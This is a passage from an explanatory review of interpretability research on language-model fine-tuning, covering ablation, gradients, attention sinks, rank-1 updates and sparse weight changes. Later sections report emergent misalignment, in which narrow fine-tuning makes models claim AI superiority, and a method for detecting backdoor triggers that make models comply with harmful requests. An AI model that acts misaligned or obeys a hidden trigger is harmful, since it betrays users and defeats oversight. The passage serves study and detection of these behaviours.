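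With the corrected method, Huang chose the top five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Deleting one of these heads reduced the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, equivalent to lowering its probability by about a third. The average reduction was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. Both are good controls, and the effect is far outside their ranges.

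Even so, the five heads may not do anything specific to copying. Huang found that deleting them hurt the model more on copying than on simple additions, but deleting random heads produced at least as large a difference with probability 0.078, or 0.274 in a larger repeat. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers. This fits the importance of early attention in *First Attentions Last*, but it could also mean that deleting early attention mainly causes general damage.

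The addition problems also show that accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small got none of them right, so no deletion could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% right on copying, where a head could become less useful without changing any answers. Huang therefore used log-probability, which changes gradually in both cases. Log-probability would also be more informative for Ye's joint ablations.

### The gradient that estimates an ablation

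The length of a weight gradient answers a different question from an ablation, even for one component and one example. Suppose a component computes the output a = Wx, and let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to a. The weight gradient is δxᵀ, and its length is ‖δ‖ × ‖x‖. An ablation replaces a with some other output a′. If the loss is roughly linear between the two, it changes by

δ · (a′ − a)

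Attribution patching uses this product of the activation gradient and the activation change. In ordinary activation patching, a researcher replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another and measures how the model's answer changes. This takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching every component from the activations on the two inputs and one backward pass.

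The two gradient measures can rank components in opposite orders. Suppose one component multiplies an input of 10 by a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 1 to the output. Another multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 5, so it contributes 5. If the loss rises by 1 for every unit removed from the output, the weight gradients have sizes 10 and 1, but deleting the components raises the loss by 1 and 5. The first component has the larger weight gradient because its input is larger. The activation gradient is the same for both, and multiplying it by the change in output gives the exact rise in loss from each deletion.

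The length of a gradient also doesn't capture direction. Two components can have weight gradients of equal length even if one changes the output in a direction that strongly affects the loss and the other in a direction that doesn't affect it. The product δ · (a′ − a) would be large for the first component and zero for the second.

The weight gradient nevertheless contains what is needed for a better estimate. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient and adding up the results gives

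ΣWᵢⱼδᵢxⱼ = δ · Wx = δ · a

The negative of this is the estimated effect of setting the component's output to zero. The identity also holds for a sum over many tokens if the ablation removes the component's output at all of them. Ye could therefore have estimated the effect of zero ablation from the gradients of the output matrices by multiplying each gradient entry by its weight before adding them up.

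Ye acknowledges that a weight gradient measures sensitivity to the weights, not a component's contribution to the output. The low correlation on sorting is therefore evidence against ranking components by the length of their weight gradients, but it doesn't show how attribution patching would perform. In a preliminary check on one model, the same gradient ranking had a correlation of −0.445 with activation patching.

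Attribution patching can be wrong because it uses a local slope to predict the effect of a large change. It predicts that deleting both of the heads whose sum the next layer caps at 1 would have no effect. When the model fits the data perfectly, the gradient of the loss is zero, so the method predicts that no component matters. Using the gradient of the correct answer's score instead avoids this problem, but not the one with the cap.

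### An open gate has a small gradient

Gates are a common case in which the local slope is misleading. A gate multiplies a signal h by a number between 0 and 1, which a network often computes with the sigmoid function:

y = σ(u)h, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

A high value of u opens the gate and a low value closes it. The derivative of the output with respect to u is

dy/du = σ(u)(1 − σ(u))h

By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights that compute u is proportional to this derivative. With h = 1, the values are:

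| u | How far the gate is open | Gradient passed to u | Output lost if the gate closes completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.998 |

The gradient is largest when the gate is half open and small when it is fully open or closed. At u = 6 the gate passes about a hundredth of the gradient it passes at u = 0, but closing it removes twice as much output. If training opens a gate permanently because the model always depends on the signal behind it, that gate will rank low by gradient when it matters most.

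How well the gradient predicts the effect of closing the gate depends heavily on where the researcher measures it. The output is a linear function of the gate's value σ(u), so the gradient with respect to σ(u) predicts the effect exactly. But moving u from 6 to −6 removes 99.5% of the signal, while the gradient with respect to u, measured at u = 6, predicts a loss of only 3%.

The gate also multiplies the gradient of the weights that compute h by σ(u), as in the toy network g·h(x) at g = 0. A part of the network can therefore have a small gradient simply because a gate has shut it off on the current inputs.

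### Cutting the gradient through gates

In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) tested what the gradient through gates contributes to training. They added gates to image classifiers. The gates follow a rule adapted from the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. For each unit, the rule averages the activity of eight neighbouring positions in the layer's input. One gate responds most when this average is near 5/8 and another when it is near 3/8. The unit's own activity determines how the rule combines the two gates.

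The rule has no adjustable weights, so training cannot change it. But training can change the activity that reaches the gates by adjusting the weights in earlier layers. The error can therefore travel back from a layer's output to its input by two routes, through the layer's learned weights and through the gates. In the deep networks, the gate route carried nearly all of the weight gradient in every layer except the last.

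Cutting this route had different consequences in different networks:

- A wide residual network, which has many layers with shortcuts between them, could no longer fit its training data.
- A fully connected network with ten hidden layers lost the smooth patterns in its final weights, along with half of a measured separation between coarse features, which persisted from layer to layer, and fine ones, which changed.
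- Resistance to noise did not change, and neither did the concentration of the gradient on the pictured object. Both effects were clearest in a small convolutional network.

A route with nearly all of the gradient was essential for fitting the data in one deep network but apparently not in the other, so the share of the gradient alone could not have distinguished them. Cohen and Gilmore conclude that the noise resistance comes from what the gates do in the forward pass, which cutting the backward route does not remove.

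The gates also caused gradients and interventions on the input to give clearly conflicting results. In both the convolutional and the fully connected network, the correct digit's score was more sensitive to digit pixels than to background pixels. Cohen and Gilmore then replaced digit pixels with random noise, and separately did the same to an equal number of background pixels.

| Network with gates | Unaltered images | Noise on the digit | Noise on the background |
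|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98.8% | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Fully connected | 96.5% | 85.3% | 79.8% |

The gradient correctly indicated which region the convolutional network relied on, but it was misleading for the fully connected network, where noise in the background did more harm. That network's input gradient came entirely through the gates. When the researchers blocked the gate routes without retraining, the gradient fell from about 0.04 per pixel to rounding error. The fixed rule is most sensitive near the digit's edges, so the gradient would be concentrated there even if the network relied on something else.

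### Gradients collect at the first token

Attention can concentrate gradients in a similar way without an explicit gate. In many language models, later tokens attend disproportionately to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute puts them where they do little harm.

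Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, show that the training signal follows the same weights backwards. Each token has a value vector, which holds the information that other tokens receive when they attend to it. If token t gives token s the attention weight aₜₛ, and gₜ is the gradient at the output for token t, the gradient for the value vector of s is

Σₜ aₜₛgₜ

A token that receives attention from many others collects gradients from all of them. Suppose 1,000 tokens each give half their attention to the first token. If their gradients are identical, the first token's value vector receives a gradient 500 times as large as a single token's. If the gradients have equal lengths but unrelated directions, the total is about 16 times as large as a single token's.

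Chen and colleagues measured gradients at the input to each attention layer in four public models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and in smaller models they trained. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the value vectors, and some through the keys, which determine how much attention a token receives. None came through the first token's query. A query determines which tokens a token attends to, and the first token can only attend to itself, so changing its query has no effect.

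An attention sink can also make a weight gradient low-rank. The gradient for the matrix that produces the value vectors is a sum of one rank-one term per token. Suppose the first token's term in a sequence of 2,048 tokens has 50 times the norm of each of the others, and the terms point in unrelated directions. The first token then supplies 55% of the gradient's energy. If a sink serves mainly as a harmless place for unused attention, the leading direction of this gradient reflects the routing of attention more than any computation specific to the text.

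The gradient's concentration depends on where one measures it. Before each attention layer, these models rescale every token's vector to a standard size. If a vector is 1,000 times as long as usual, a small change to it has only a thousandth of the usual effect after rescaling, so the gradient shrinks by the same factor as it passes back through the rescaling. First tokens often have extremely large vectors, called massive activations. The gradient at these tokens grew much larger inside the attention layer but usually changed little in the main stream between layers.

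Chen and colleagues argue that models learn massive activations partly because they weaken these concentrated gradients. They tested this by training models with a modification that reduces the gradient through the value vectors, and control models in which only the backward pass changes. In both cases the attention sinks remained, but the massive activations were much smaller. This is strong evidence that a concentrated gradient can shape a prominent feature of the trained model. An unusually large activation may therefore be a response to gradients during training, so its size doesn't show that it carries important information.

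A learned gate can reduce the concentration too. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied models that multiply each attention output by a sigmoid gate. Because the gate multiplies the output on the way forward, it also multiplies the gradient on the way back. They trained a model with 410 million weights with and without such gates:

| Measure for the first token | Without gates | With gates |
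|---|---|---|
| Share of attention received | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Value gradient, relative to the average of other tokens | 25.4 | 5.67 |

Part of this reduction comes from the smaller attention sink, since fewer gradients then reach the first token. To isolate the effect of the gates, Kim, Shin and Park recalculated the first-token gradients of a gated model with about a billion weights, removing the gates' factor but keeping the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed. The gates weakened the gradient considerably in every layer.

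The two versions of the smaller model predicted text about equally well, judging by simple predictors trained on each layer's output. So a model can lose most of this gradient concentration without an obvious loss of ability. Deleting the first token's value vector from a trained model would be a different test, because a model that has learned to use a sink may depend on the sink.

### Training only a mask on the gates

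Gates can also be an effective place to change a model. In many language models, each feed-forward block has a gate projection, a matrix whose output controls how strongly the block's other signals pass through. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* (ICML 2026) describes a way to fine-tune a model by learning which weights in these matrices to set to zero, leaving the rest at their original values.

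The method deletes fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights, or fewer than 4 million in a model with 8 billion. In the largest models tested, it matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning with supervised examples, with reinforcement learning, and with distillation, in which a teacher model rates the outputs of the model being trained. With reinforcement learning, the gap to full fine-tuning narrowed steadily as models grew from 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The models with deleted weights also kept their accuracy on earlier tasks, while the accuracy of fully fine-tuned models drifted.

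A tiny change confined to gates can therefore be enough to adapt a model, but the rest of the model still performs the computation, as h does in the toy network g·h(x). The result also doesn't establish that full fine-tuning works through the same gates. The mask's changes were closer to those of full fine-tuning than any other compact method's in the comparison, according to three measures of overall shape, but two updates can have similar shapes and still change different weights.

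Removing these weights improves the model on the new task, so before fine-tuning they were hurting its performance on that task. The "war" neuron seems to work similarly, since deleting it makes the model predict "war" more often. An ablation score that measures only lost accuracy would rank such components as unimportant, or give them a negative score, even though intervening on them strongly changes what the model does.

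## Keeping only the leading directions of a fine-tuning update

Deleting a few gate weights is one way to adapt a model with a very small change. Another is to fine-tune all the weights and then discard most of the change. The transplanting test uses this second approach and requires only two copies of the model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after.

The researcher splits the weight difference for each matrix into its singular directions:

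ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input pattern, each u is an output pattern, and the strongest term comes first. The researcher adds only the first term, or the first few, to the original matrix and tests the result. If accuracy was 40% before fine-tuning and 80% after it, and the truncated model reaches 70%, the leading directions recover three quarters of the gain. A "rank-1" model in this sense has one new direction in every matrix, so a large language model still has hundreds of new directions in total.

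### A full-rank change with one strong direction

Suppose a weight difference has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. Its exact rank is 100. The squared singular values add up to 100 + 99 = 199, so the first direction has about 50% of the energy and each of the others about 0.5%. The change would seem to have no structure if we looked only at its rank, although one direction is ten times as strong as any other.

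A direction can also stand out without having much of the energy. If the example had 2,600 singular values of one instead of ninety-nine, the first direction would still be ten times as strong as each of the others, but it would have only 3.7% of the energy. Updates from reinforcement learning look more like this second case. Their exact rank is close to the maximum, and *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large first singular value followed by a long, slowly falling tail that has almost all the energy.

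Neither the rank nor the energy kept determines how much of the behaviour survives truncation. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) found that keeping 50 directions per matrix in small transformers preserved about 88% of the energy, but accuracy stayed at chance until 80 to 100 directions were kept. In reinforcement learning, keeping a few per cent of the energy can apparently be enough to preserve the behaviour.

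### One direction per matrix after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the truncation test to models trained this way. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families, and most had between 7 and 32 billion weights. The main experiments cover five algorithms (PPO, RLOO, GRPO, Dr.GRPO and DAPO). The paper reports eight models and seven training methods in its abstract, but 13 models and ten methods in its introduction.

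Cai and colleagues report that the rank-1 models kept an average of 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning ability. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, some rank-1 models did better than the fully trained ones.

The score is the rank-1 model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's, so it includes whatever the model could do before fine-tuning. For example, after 5% of its DAPO training, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model solved 62.25% of the MATH-500 problems, already 77% of its final accuracy. A high ratio is therefore less impressive than recovering the same percentage of the accuracy gained through fine-tuning.

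An experiment with Kuhn poker, a simple card game, largely avoids this problem because the model was poor at the game at first. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model by having it play against itself. Its win rate against one of Google's Gemini models rose from 3% early in training to 65% at the end, and the rank-1 version won 62% of its games. This is good evidence that one direction per matrix can restore nearly all of a learned skill, although the team strengthened those directions before testing them.

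### How much the rescaling matters

Before adding the leading piece to the original model, Cai and colleagues multiply it by

α = ‖ΔW‖ / σ₁

where ‖ΔW‖ is the length of the whole weight difference. This makes the leading piece equally long. In the example with ninety-nine ones, α is √199/10, or 1.4. For a DAPO-trained model, the leading piece had on average 19.3% of the update's length, which is about 3.7% of its energy, so α was around 5.

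The rank-1 model therefore moves the weights along the leading direction about five times as far as training did, so it differs from the trained model with the other directions removed. Ye and colleagues, who use the same procedure, write that the leading component would be too small to have an effect without rescaling. When Cai and colleagues varied the length of the rank-1 update, performance rose quickly at first and peaked at about 0.7 times the length of the full update. For the DAPO figures, that is still between three and four times as far as training moved the weights along this direction.

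Rescaling can make a direction look more important than it was in the trained model. Suppose that ten directions each add 1 to a score, and the new behaviour appears when the score reaches 5. The fully trained model has a score of 10. The leading direction alone gives a score of 1, which is too low. Multiplying it by 5 produces the behaviour, but so would multiplying any of the other nine by 5. The result therefore doesn't show that the leading direction produced the behaviour in the trained model, where it supplied a tenth of the score.

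Something like this may happen in real models. Cai and colleagues also tested directions one at a time and found that several of the stronger ones improved reasoning substantially, though less than the first. Performance fell with the singular value. The paper does not say whether they rescaled each weaker direction in the same way. If they did, the decline shows that the leading direction is better for reasoning. If not, the weaker directions may have done worse only because they were shorter.

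The comparisons also don't include random directions of the same length. A completely random rank-1 matrix would be a weak control, because its effect on an internal vector h is proportional to v · h, and a random v is nearly perpendicular to most such vectors. A stricter control would keep the trained input pattern v₁ and randomise only the output pattern u₁. The result supports the claim that strengthening the leading direction is sufficient, but does not yet show that this direction works better than a random one.

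### Why supervised fine-tuning seems different

Cai and colleagues argue that the result is characteristic of reinforcement learning, because truncation worked much less well for other kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows their results on MATH-500, with each accuracy given as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Fine-tuning method | Average length of ΔW | Leading direction's share of the length | Accuracy with one direction | Accuracy with 90% of directions |
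|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on a teacher's answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23.25% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 46.75% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.45% | 56.4% | 89.25% |
| DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers | 0.79 | 11.42% | 62.25% | 93.25% |
| Reinforcement learning with DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |

The longer a method's update, the lower its rank-1 accuracy. Accuracy follows the leading direction's share much less closely, since the method with the second-highest share has the lowest accuracy. The size of the update may therefore matter more than its concentration. The supervised run also used a learning rate ten times that of the reinforcement learning runs, so the methods differ in more than the source of the training signal.

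Adding the leading piece of the supervised fine-tuning update seems to have broken the model, not just failed to restore the gain, because the score was only 2.5%. The run started from the same 8-billion-weight Qwen model that solved 62.25% of the problems after a little reinforcement learning, and that model would almost certainly have scored far higher if left unchanged. Rescaling is a plausible cause, because it made the leading piece 13 times as long, and the full update was already about a thousand times as long as DAPO's.

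Rescaling cannot explain the accuracy loss in the last column, though. The weakest tenth of the directions have at most a tenth of the energy, so rescaling after their removal lengthens the rest by no more than about 5%. Yet the supervised model lost more than half its accuracy. Either its weak directions were important, as in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, or such a large update is sensitive to small changes. Comparing supervised and reinforcement learning updates of equal length would help separate the effect of the training method from that of the update's size.

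### Truncating repeatedly during training

Ye and colleagues truncated the update during training. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated change in the weights with its leading piece. The models earned lower rewards on the training problems than models trained normally, but did only slightly worse on the test problems.

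They conclude that the discarded directions mostly fitted the training problems. Truncating every ten steps is more informative than truncating once at the end, because the discarded directions couldn't build up over hundreds of steps. But all directions were available between truncations, so the experiment doesn't show that the network can learn along the leading direction alone.

They also examined what rank-1 models lose. These are the scores of one model on tests outside mathematics:

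| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After RLVR | Rank-1 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 78.66 | 78.18 | 74.64 |
| General knowledge | 74.64 | 74.29 | 71.15 |
| Harder general knowledge | 45.01 | 52.93 | 49.57 |
| Safety | 78.34 | 77.41 | 73.22 |

Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the weaker directions maintain the model's other abilities. But the instruction-tuned model in the first column, apparently the starting point for the other two, lacks those directions and does better than the rank-1 version on three of the four tests. The damage must therefore come from adding the strengthened leading direction. This direction might have side effects even at its normal strength, which the weaker directions offset, or the side effects might appear only because it was rescaled. Testing the leading direction at its original strength would help distinguish these explanations.

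One model's safety score improved from 45.22 to 66.14 after truncation. Its training had included two rounds of supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and Ye and colleagues suggest that truncation reduced the forgetting those rounds had caused.

### Training at rank 1 from the start

Truncation discards directions after training has used them. LoRA makes this unnecessary because the researcher chooses the rank of the update before training. It freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix, called an adapter, that is added to them. At rank 1, the change to a weight matrix is baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. The adapter adds b to the layer's output in proportion to how strongly the input matches the pattern a.

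Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained such adapters on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The training data were 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. The adapters had fewer than 0.03% as many adjustable weights as the model, and recovered between 73% and 90% of the gain from fine-tuning every weight:

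| Test | Original model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

These percentages are shares of the gain, so they are stricter than the ratios of Cai and colleagues. By the ratio measure, the original model already scores 90% on MATH-500. The AIME figures are less precise than they look, because the test has only 30 problems. Compared with the original model, the adapters solved 8 more problems and full fine-tuning solved 11 more.

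This was supervised fine-tuning, for which Cai and colleagues found one direction useless. The models and datasets differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the two results are compatible if rank-1 training finds a compact solution that ordinary supervised training doesn't use. Success with a restricted change doesn't show whether unrestricted training makes the same change, as in the earlier toy problem with 100 weights that must sum to 1.

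Ye and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters with GRPO and compared them with the leading components of the full weight difference. The cosine similarity was close to zero throughout the network. The output patterns matched better than the input patterns, which they attribute to the nature of reinforcement learning.

The way LoRA training usually begins offers a simpler explanation. The vector a starts at random values and b starts at zero. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the gradient for b is Ga and the gradient for a is Gᵀb, which is zero at first. So b begins to learn immediately, while a stays near its random starting point for longer. The similarity between two rank-1 matrices is the product of the similarities of their two sides:

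cos(baᵀ, u₁v₁ᵀ) = cos(b, u₁) × cos(a, v₁)

With 4,096 inputs, a random vector a typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with v₁, so the overall similarity would be close to zero even if b matched u₁ perfectly. The low figure shows that an adapter is a poor guide to the input patterns in a full update, but it doesn't show that the adapters affect the output differently.

### A rank-1 change that produces broad bad behaviour

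A model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, sometimes behaves badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by claiming that AI is superior to humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In an Alignment Forum post, lead authors Ed and Anna report that a single rank-1 adapter can cause it in the 48-layer model Qwen2.5-14B.

They also looked for a direction in the model's activations, the internal vectors it computes as it writes. They took a model with nine rank-1 adapters, trained on bad medical advice, and subtracted the average activation during its acceptable answers from the average during its misaligned ones. Removing the resulting direction from the activations had a large effect:

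| Fine-tuned model | Directions removed | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 9 rank-1 adapters | A separate one for each layer | 11.25% | 0% |
| Medical advice, 9 rank-1 adapters | A single one | 11.25% | 1% |
| Extreme sports, 336 rank-32 adapters | A single one from the medical model | 20.2% | 4.5% |

The third row is the most impressive because the direction came from a model with different training data and much smaller adapters. Adding similar directions to the original model also made it give misaligned answers up to 50% of the time. These results are strong causal evidence for a shared direction in the activations.

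The misalignment direction differs from the direction that training added to the weights. The output vector b of a single rank-1 adapter had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. Random vectors with the same number of entries (5,120) typically have a similarity of about 0.014. When Ed and Anna removed the misalignment direction from b, misaligned answers fell by 30%, compared with 76% when they removed it from the activations at that layer.

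The first of these figures shows that a small share of a vector's energy can account for a much larger share of its effect. A cosine of 0.04 corresponds to 0.16% of the vector's energy, yet removing that part eliminated almost a third of the behaviour. Most of the remaining effect seems to pass through later layers. Adding b and adding the misalignment direction changed later activations in fairly similar ways, with a cosine similarity of 0.42. So even when the entire change to a matrix is one direction, later layers can turn it into something else before it affects the answer.

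*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can also learn the harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. This required an extra training penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions have moved. Without the penalty, training tended to produce the general solution, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned. That solution had lower loss and was more robust to disturbances. At least two directions are therefore sufficient for the narrow task, and showing that one of them is sufficient doesn't show which one ordinary training would produce.

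### Leading directions as detectors

A leading direction may be useful even if it doesn't contain the whole mechanism. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses such directions to monitor fine-tuned models whose training data are secret. One danger in these models is a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

For nearly every layer, the method takes the weight differences of the two matrices that write into the model's main stream of activations and keeps the 20 leading output patterns from each. While the model handles ordinary conversations, the method records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each pattern. It then flags any input whose similarity to a pattern falls outside that pattern's range.

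Among n ordinary inputs, the latest one has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value so far along a given direction and a 1/n chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. The measured false alarm rates for backdoored models were below 1%.

The method detected most backdoors reliably. After full fine-tuning, it caught every use of two kinds of trigger and 93% of uses of a third. In five models backdoored through reinforcement learning, it caught 99.8%. Its main failure was on a LoRA model with several alternative triggers, where it flagged only 27% of prompts and 67% of completed answers, although Zhong and Raghunathan write that it caught at least 93% in all nine setups. They attribute the failure to trigger words that were common in ordinary conversations. With rarer words,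 the rate rose to 53% for prompts but only to 70% for completed answers.

The method was also tested on models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. It flagged 91% of questions about the subject for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% for one trained to suppress harmful content, but only 36% for Zephyr-RMU, which was trained to remove hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge.

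Subtracting the original weights is important to this success. When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original ones, detection stayed perfect for two of the five reinforcement learning backdoors but fell to 7% for another. A further comparison with weak or random directions would show how much it matters to choose the leading ones. In one backdoored model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it ranked only twelfth in its matrix. This fits the weak form of the hypothesis better than the strong form, because the weak form treats the leading directions only as a shortlist.

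The method can also suggest what a model's developers trained it to do. In a million conversations, 26 of the directions from a Qwen model responded to something related to emoji, compared with one or two for Llama and OLMo. Qwen also used emoji more often, in 50% of test replies, against 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But the number of directions doesn't reliably show how much of the training data covered a topic. Politics made up 2 to 4% of a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning data and produced no matching direction, while prompts for an image generator made up about 0.1% and produced three.

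### Detecting a behaviour and locating its cause

A direction can detect an input without being involved in the response to it. Suppose a trigger makes fine-tuned weights add 3 to one output channel and 1 to another, and later layers use only the second. The change is exactly rank 1, and its output pattern, (3, 1), detects the trigger perfectly, but 90% of its energy is in the first channel, which has no effect on the answer.

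*Watch the Weights* reports a similar separation. In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoors were not properly established until about step 250, but the method already caught every use of two of the three trigger types at step 100. The directions therefore responded to those triggers before the harmful behaviour had fully developed.

Detecting relevant questions reliably didn't guarantee control over the model's answers either. The method flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter, but removing the flagged directions from the activations did not restore the correct knowledge. In one example, the altered model named R. L. Stine as the author of the series. In Zephyr-RMU, detection was poor, but with more sensitive thresholds, removing directions restored 77% of the lost performance on a test of hazardous biology.

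Ward and colleagues' adapters also show why an interpretable signal needs a causal test. Some adapters responded to recognisable features of the text, such as the word "Wait" in a chain of reasoning. But attempts to steer the model along individual adapter directions were inconclusive, and often needed more than 50 times the normal strength to have a noticeable effect.

Ablation showed more clearly which parts of the added change matter. Removing all the attention adapters left the model better than the original, but removing all the feed-forward adapters caused a severe decline. The adapters on the feed-forward gates had the largest average effect on the model's predictions. These results don't identify the original circuits that respond to the added change.

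Cai and colleagues also compared modules, the individual weight matrices in each layer. They ranked the modules by how closely the leading output pattern tracked accuracy during training, then inserted the rank-1 changes for about a third of them at a time. Inserting the higher-ranked groups gave higher accuracy. Since the groups were the same size, this suggests that some modules contribute more than others. The tracking score alone would be weak evidence, because a regression on thousands of numbers per checkpoint can fit almost any trend.

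Much of the reasoning seems to come from weights that the leading directions barely change. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues had a rank-1 model write only the first 20 tokens of each answer and the original model write the rest. The original model then performed nearly as well as the fully trained one. The openings often included words, such as "Alright", that the original model would not have chosen. One direction per matrix may therefore be enough to start the model on a better line of reasoning, which it carries out using components that existed before fine-tuning, like the circuit h behind its gate.

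## Sparse fine-tuning updates and random subsets of weights

If a fine-tuned model still does most of its reasoning with components from earlier training, fine-tuning may need to change only a few weights. Published models seem to fit this idea. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten language models before and after fine-tuning with a total of seven algorithms that learn from rewards or preferences. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights appeared unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

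A weight counted as unchanged if it had moved by at most 0.00001. For some models, the share of unchanged weights depends heavily on this threshold. Lowering it to 0.00000001 reduced the share from 96.0% to 71.8% for a model trained with the KTO algorithm, and from 80.8% to 52.5% for one trained with PPO. For a model trained with GRPO, the share hardly changed, from 68.5% to 68.1%.

Almost every matrix had a similar proportion of changed weights, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. Most weights also stayed unchanged through long training. In one run with the PRIME algorithm, the unchanged share fell at first and then levelled off near 80%, and 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were still unchanged after 8,000 steps. This suggests that a small subnetwork, spread thinly through the whole model, accounts for the change.

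### Retraining the changed weights alone

The inference resembles the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed for networks trained from scratch. The hypothesis is that a large network contains a much smaller one that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone. Researchers find these "winning tickets" by pruning, which means repeatedly training the network and deleting some of its weights.

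Mukherjee and colleagues claim a stronger result for fine-tuning. When they retrained only the weights that full training had changed, average test accuracy was 41.9% with DPO, compared with 40.3% for full training, and 72.2% with PRIME, compared with 69.8%. The retrained models also had nearly the same weights as the fully trained ones. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, and with PRIME, 90.5% did. With both methods, all the weights agreed to within 0.0001.

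The frozen weights match by design, which makes this agreement less striking. If the PRIME subnetwork had about 23% of the weights, as in the released PRIME model, the 9.5% that disagree are about two fifths of the trainable weights. The looser threshold is also hard to interpret. At the learning rate in these runs, 0.0000005, a weight needs roughly 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001, so many weights of the original model might pass the same test.

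The success of the retraining is also largely unsurprising. By definition, a finished model differs from the original only in the weights whose stored values changed, so freezing the others prevents only temporary changes and those below the threshold. Retraining a random subset of the same size as a control would make the experiment more informative.

Two DPO runs with different random seeds each changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights that changed in the first run, 60.5% also changed in the second, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Of the weights that changed in another DPO run, 59.1% also changed in a PRIME run on different data, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Something about the pretrained model therefore makes certain weights more likely to change, but it need not be their role in the computation.

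### How rounding hides a change

The bfloat16 number format is one reason some weights are more likely to change visibly than others. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. The spacing doubles at every power of two, so large weights have coarser steps than small ones. A change shows only if it moves the weight at least about half a step, assuming the weight starts exactly on a bfloat16 value.

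| Weight | Spacing of bfloat16 values | Change needed | Result of adding 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | 0.000061 | Rounds back to the old value |
| 0.002 | 0.0000153 | 0.0000076 | Moves up two steps |

The same change is therefore lost on the larger weight but recorded on the smaller one. A fixed threshold of 0.00001 can also miss a change of several steps in a very small weight. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a relative threshold equivalent to checking whether the stored values are identical. With this test, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model trained for an unusually long time.

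Rounding also makes the nearly full rank of these updates less informative. Suppose that training adds 0.00003 to every weight in this matrix:

```
| 0.02    0.002 |
| 0.002   0.02  |
```

The change has rank 1 because all its entries are equal. After rounding, only the two small weights have changed, and the remaining change has rank 2. In a large matrix, rounding can similarly turn a low-rank change into a patchy one of nearly full rank. So the high exact ranks are compatible with the finding that strengthening one direction per matrix can recover most of the gain.

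### Small steps in policy space

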